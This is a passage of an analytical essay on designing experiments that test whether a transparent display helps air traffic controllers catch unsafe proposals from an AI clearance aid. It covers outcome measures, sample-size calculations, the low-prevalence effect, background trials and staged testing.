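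A controller may decide faster because the display has saved some arithmetic, or because the controller has stopped checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they resolved a defect that the automatic checks had not caught, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. An average over all proposals would hide such a difference, so the experimenters should report times for sound and unsafe proposals separately.

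### Situation awareness, workload and trust

The best-supported way to measure situation awareness is to freeze the simulation, hide the displays and ask participants what is happening, as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does. *Measuring Situation Awareness (2026)* covers 14 systematic reviews of at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected a difference researchers expected in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. A rival method that asks questions while the task continues detected an expected difference in only 64 percent.

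These figures are less impressive than they look, because a tool gets credit for confirming what researchers expected, and studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished. The evidence for SAGAT's validity also comes from two reviews by Mica Endsley, who developed the technique. Still, the case for self-ratings is much weaker. They mostly don't correlate with answers to factual questions, and they seem to reflect how confident people feel.

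Freezing has two drawbacks in this experiment. A question such as "Which aircraft will Flight A pass closest to?" could alert the controller to the conflict that the experimenters have planted. Freezing every three to six minutes, as recommended, would also interrupt a two-hour session at least 20 times. It would be better to measure situation awareness in separate, shorter runs.

Even a good measure of situation awareness cannot replace the miss rate. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness (2026)*, a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

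Workload ratings depend on when and how researchers ask. In one experiment that Watkins and colleagues describe, 45 students with no nuclear experience carried out emergency procedures in a simulator. The automation either waited for their approval or went ahead unless they stopped it. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire the students filled in afterwards. But they reported more workload on a single question asked during the work when the automation went ahead without waiting for approval.

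An extra task can show how much attention people have to spare. The students also had to acknowledge changes on a group of gauges. Across this experiment and a second one, performance on such extra monitoring was only about 60 percent, although the main work seemed easy. For controllers, the extra task could be answering routine calls from a neighbouring sector.

Trust questionnaires are the least useful of these measures for the safety case. Watkins and colleagues found that trust ratings did not correlate strongly with how much people depended on the automation. Griffiths and colleagues found that students caught more of the automation's failures when their trust was above their own average, but an earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues,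 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

Confidence is no more reliable. The programmers in the coding experiment rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 percent of the hidden defects they failed to resolve.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining task outcomes with measures of workload, awareness and teamwork. This is sensible for explaining a result, but testing six unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent significance level gives a 26 percent chance of at least one false positive. Experimenters should therefore name the miss rate as the main outcome before they start.

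### How many controllers the experiment needs

Suppose controllers miss 10 percent of unsafe proposals with the plain display and 5 percent with the transparent one. The experimenters want an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level. If all outcomes are independent, the number of unsafe proposals they need for each display is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

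where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With 0.10 and 0.05, this gives 432. A slightly more exact formula gives 435.

The outcomes are not independent, though, because some controllers are more careful than others. Ten proposals judged by one person therefore contain less information than ten judged by different people. If the correlation between two outcomes from the same controller is 0.1, the experimenters have to multiply the sample by

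1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The experimenters then need about 827 unsafe proposals for each display, or 83 controllers with ten each. Two separate groups would require 166 controllers. Giving each controller 20 proposals would reduce the number of controllers per display to 64, but no number of proposals would reduce it below 44.

Letting every controller use both displays is much more efficient, because a careful controller is careful with both and the difference between people largely cancels out. For each controller, the experimenters subtract the miss rate with the transparent display from the miss rate with the plain one. If carefulness carries over fully from one display to the other, the variance of this difference is

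(0.09 + 0.0475) × 1.9/10 − 2 × 0.1 × √(0.09 × 0.0475) = 0.013

The experiment then needs 7.85 × 0.013/0.05², or about 41, controllers in total. If carefulness carries over only half as strongly, it needs about 62. With 17 controllers, as in ENAC's remote tower experiment, the chance of detecting the difference would be little more than 40 percent even in the favourable case.

If each controller uses both displays, one who learns from the transparent display how the aid goes wrong may catch more errors with the plain display afterwards. This would make the difference between the displays look smaller. Half the controllers should therefore start with the transparent display and half with the plain one, and the experimenters should check whether the order affected the results.

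A successful result would still leave the safety case incomplete. With 50 unsafe proposals per million getting past the filter, a 5 percent miss rate means 2.5 accepted unsafe clearances per million, two and a half times the target.

### The trouble with planting unsafe proposals

Testing whether controllers meet the target requires a different sample. Without the filter, they may miss at most one unsafe proposal in 1,000, and by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 unsafe proposals without a miss to show this. With the filter, they may miss one in 50, so 150 without a miss would be enough if the outcomes were independent. This is a strong practical argument for the filter, since 15 controllers could judge 150 unsafe proposals in a single session each.

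But the controllers in that session would encounter an unsafe proposal every 12 minutes on average, whereas in service they would encounter one about every 330 hours. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in images like those baggage screeners see. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

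The effect appears to continue at much lower frequencies. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found very poor detection of the rarest items. The effect also extends beyond still images that people can study at leisure. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) report in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* that people often miss rare hazards in road scenes they see only briefly.

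Controllers may be less vulnerable than these searchers because they follow the traffic continuously and often have their own solution in mind before the aid proposes one. Nobody knows how much this protects them. If misses rose from 2 to 8 percent, a smaller proportional increase than in the laboratory, the aid would go from meeting its target to exceeding it fourfold.

A second controller might help less than hoped. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI (2026)*, which concerns people who sort images of blood cells, points out that workers who all see few positive cases can come to make the same errors. Two controllers who had each accepted thousands of sound proposals might likewise both accept the same unsafe one.

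Planted errors can change behaviour within a single session. In the coding experiment, programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from six people, but the results suggest that a controller is more alert to the tenth unsafe proposal in a session than to the first, especially if the ninth was obvious.

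### Getting closer to real conditions

One remedy is a first-failure trial, in which each controller gets a single unsafe proposal after a long run of sound ones. This comes closest to what will happen in service, but it needs many participants because each can be tested only once. Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 10 to 5 percent would take 435 controllers for each display. If first failures are much easier to miss, fewer would be needed. For example, detecting a fall from 40 to 20 percent would take about 82 for each display. Griffiths and colleagues gave each student six failures of the automation, so their results are little help in predicting how people respond to the first.

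Longer sessions would also help. A controller who worked with the aid in the simulator for four hours a day on ten days would see 2,400 proposals. If two were unsafe, the rate would be one in 1,200, still about 17 times the rate in service. The experimenters could then compare how often controllers missed unsafe proposals at rates of one in 12, one in 120 and one in 1,200. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold drop in frequency changes detection by about the same amount. If controllers followed a similar pattern, the experimenters would have some evidence for extrapolating to the in-service rate of one in 20,000.

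The operator might also try to keep controllers alert after the aid enters service. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. False alarms also rose, which suggests that the improvement came partly from people becoming readier to report a target. For controllers, the equivalent would be regular simulator sessions with many unsafe proposals. An experiment should test how long the benefit lasts and how many sound proposals controllers reject as a result.

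### Running the aid in the background

The makers can also connect the aid to live radar and record its proposals without showing them to controllers. If the aid ran in 100 sectors around the clock and made one proposal a minute in each, it would make about a million proposals a week. At the assumed rate, about 50 of these would be unsafe.

The makers could then plant these real errors in the simulator instead of invented ones. This would remove one of the experiment's main weaknesses, because a display that helps with invented errors may not help with the errors the aid actually makes.

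As with replayed traffic, analysts need a model of what would have happened next. The simulation described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace (2026)* could be a starting point. It is designed for training and evaluating AI agents, and its developers compared it with 31 exercises from a controller training course. They say that using such agents in live operations would take substantial further technical validation and regulatory work.

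To estimate *m* as well, spare controllers could watch the live traffic and accept or reject proposals without their decisions taking effect. At the natural rate of unsafe proposals, they would have to judge 3 million proposals to see 150 unsafe ones. This would take 50,000 hours, or about 1,000 hours each for fifty controllers. They might also check less carefully than a controller whose mistake could cause a collision, because they would have no responsibility for the traffic.

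### From novices to professionals

Licensed controllers are scarce, so it makes sense to test ideas on other people first. The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, where Watkins and colleagues worked, used novices in its first three large experiments. They worked in a simplified nuclear control room with 43 percent fewer controls on the panels, which was meant to make the work about as complex for them as the full panels are for operators. A fourth experiment tested formerly licensed operators and added a full-scale simulator. The operators' workload followed a pattern broadly similar to the novices', with some differences in detail.

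This supports using novices for tasks that consist of following rules, such as finding a gauge and checking its value. Watkins and colleagues caution that their findings on trust may not apply to experienced operators. They also argue that when a plant adopts a new design, nobody has much experience with it. That argument only partly applies to the clearance aid, because controllers would be new to the aid but would already know traffic, and they use that knowledge to recognise a bad clearance.

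The makers could therefore proceed in stages:

| Stage | People | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task on a desktop computer | Several hundred students | Which displays confuse people, and how misses change as errors become rarer |
| Full simulator, ten unsafe proposals per display | 41 to 62 licensed controllers | Whether the transparent display reduces misses when errors are frequent |
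| Full simulator, one unsafe proposal each | About 160 licensed controllers | Whether the reduction also holds for a first failure, if the effect is large |
| Background trial | Analysts | How often the aid is wrong in real traffic, and how |
| Limited use in a quiet sector | Controllers on duty | Whether problems appear that the earlier stages missed |

The background trial can begin while testing with students is still under way, and its results should guide the choice of errors for the full simulator. A display that fails with students may still work for controllers, but one that nobody can read in time is not worth testing on them. Success with students is a reason to move to the next stage, but it should not count as evidence for *m*.

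### What would count for and against transparency

Before the trial, the makers should write down what they will conclude from each possible result. Otherwise, they could present almost any outcome as a success, since at least one of the measures is likely to improve.

| Result with the transparent display | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Fewer misses, no more rejections of sound proposals, and the same pattern for first failures | Transparency makes this aid safer to supervise |
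| Fewer misses, but many more rejections of sound proposals | Controllers may only have become more cautious |
| Fewer misses only when errors are frequent | The benefit may not exist in service |
| More sound proposals accepted, with misses unchanged | The display makes the work more efficient, not safer |
| Better situation awareness or more trust, with misses unchanged | Better understanding or trust did not lead to safer decisions |
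| More misses | The display is harmful in these conditions |

The experimenters need to define "misses unchanged." Suppose the 41 controllers have a 10 percent miss rate with both displays. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 4 percentage points in each direction, so the transparent display could still have cut the miss rate from 10 to 6 percent. Ruling out a benefit of more than 2 points would take about 156 controllers. With fewer, the experimenters should call the result inconclusive.

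A negative result would count against only one display for one aid. Supporters of transparency could reasonably reply that a better design might have worked, but they would have to specify that design and test it. A positive result would be limited too, because it would not carry over to an aid with different errors, or to this aid if retraining changed the kinds of mistakes it makes.
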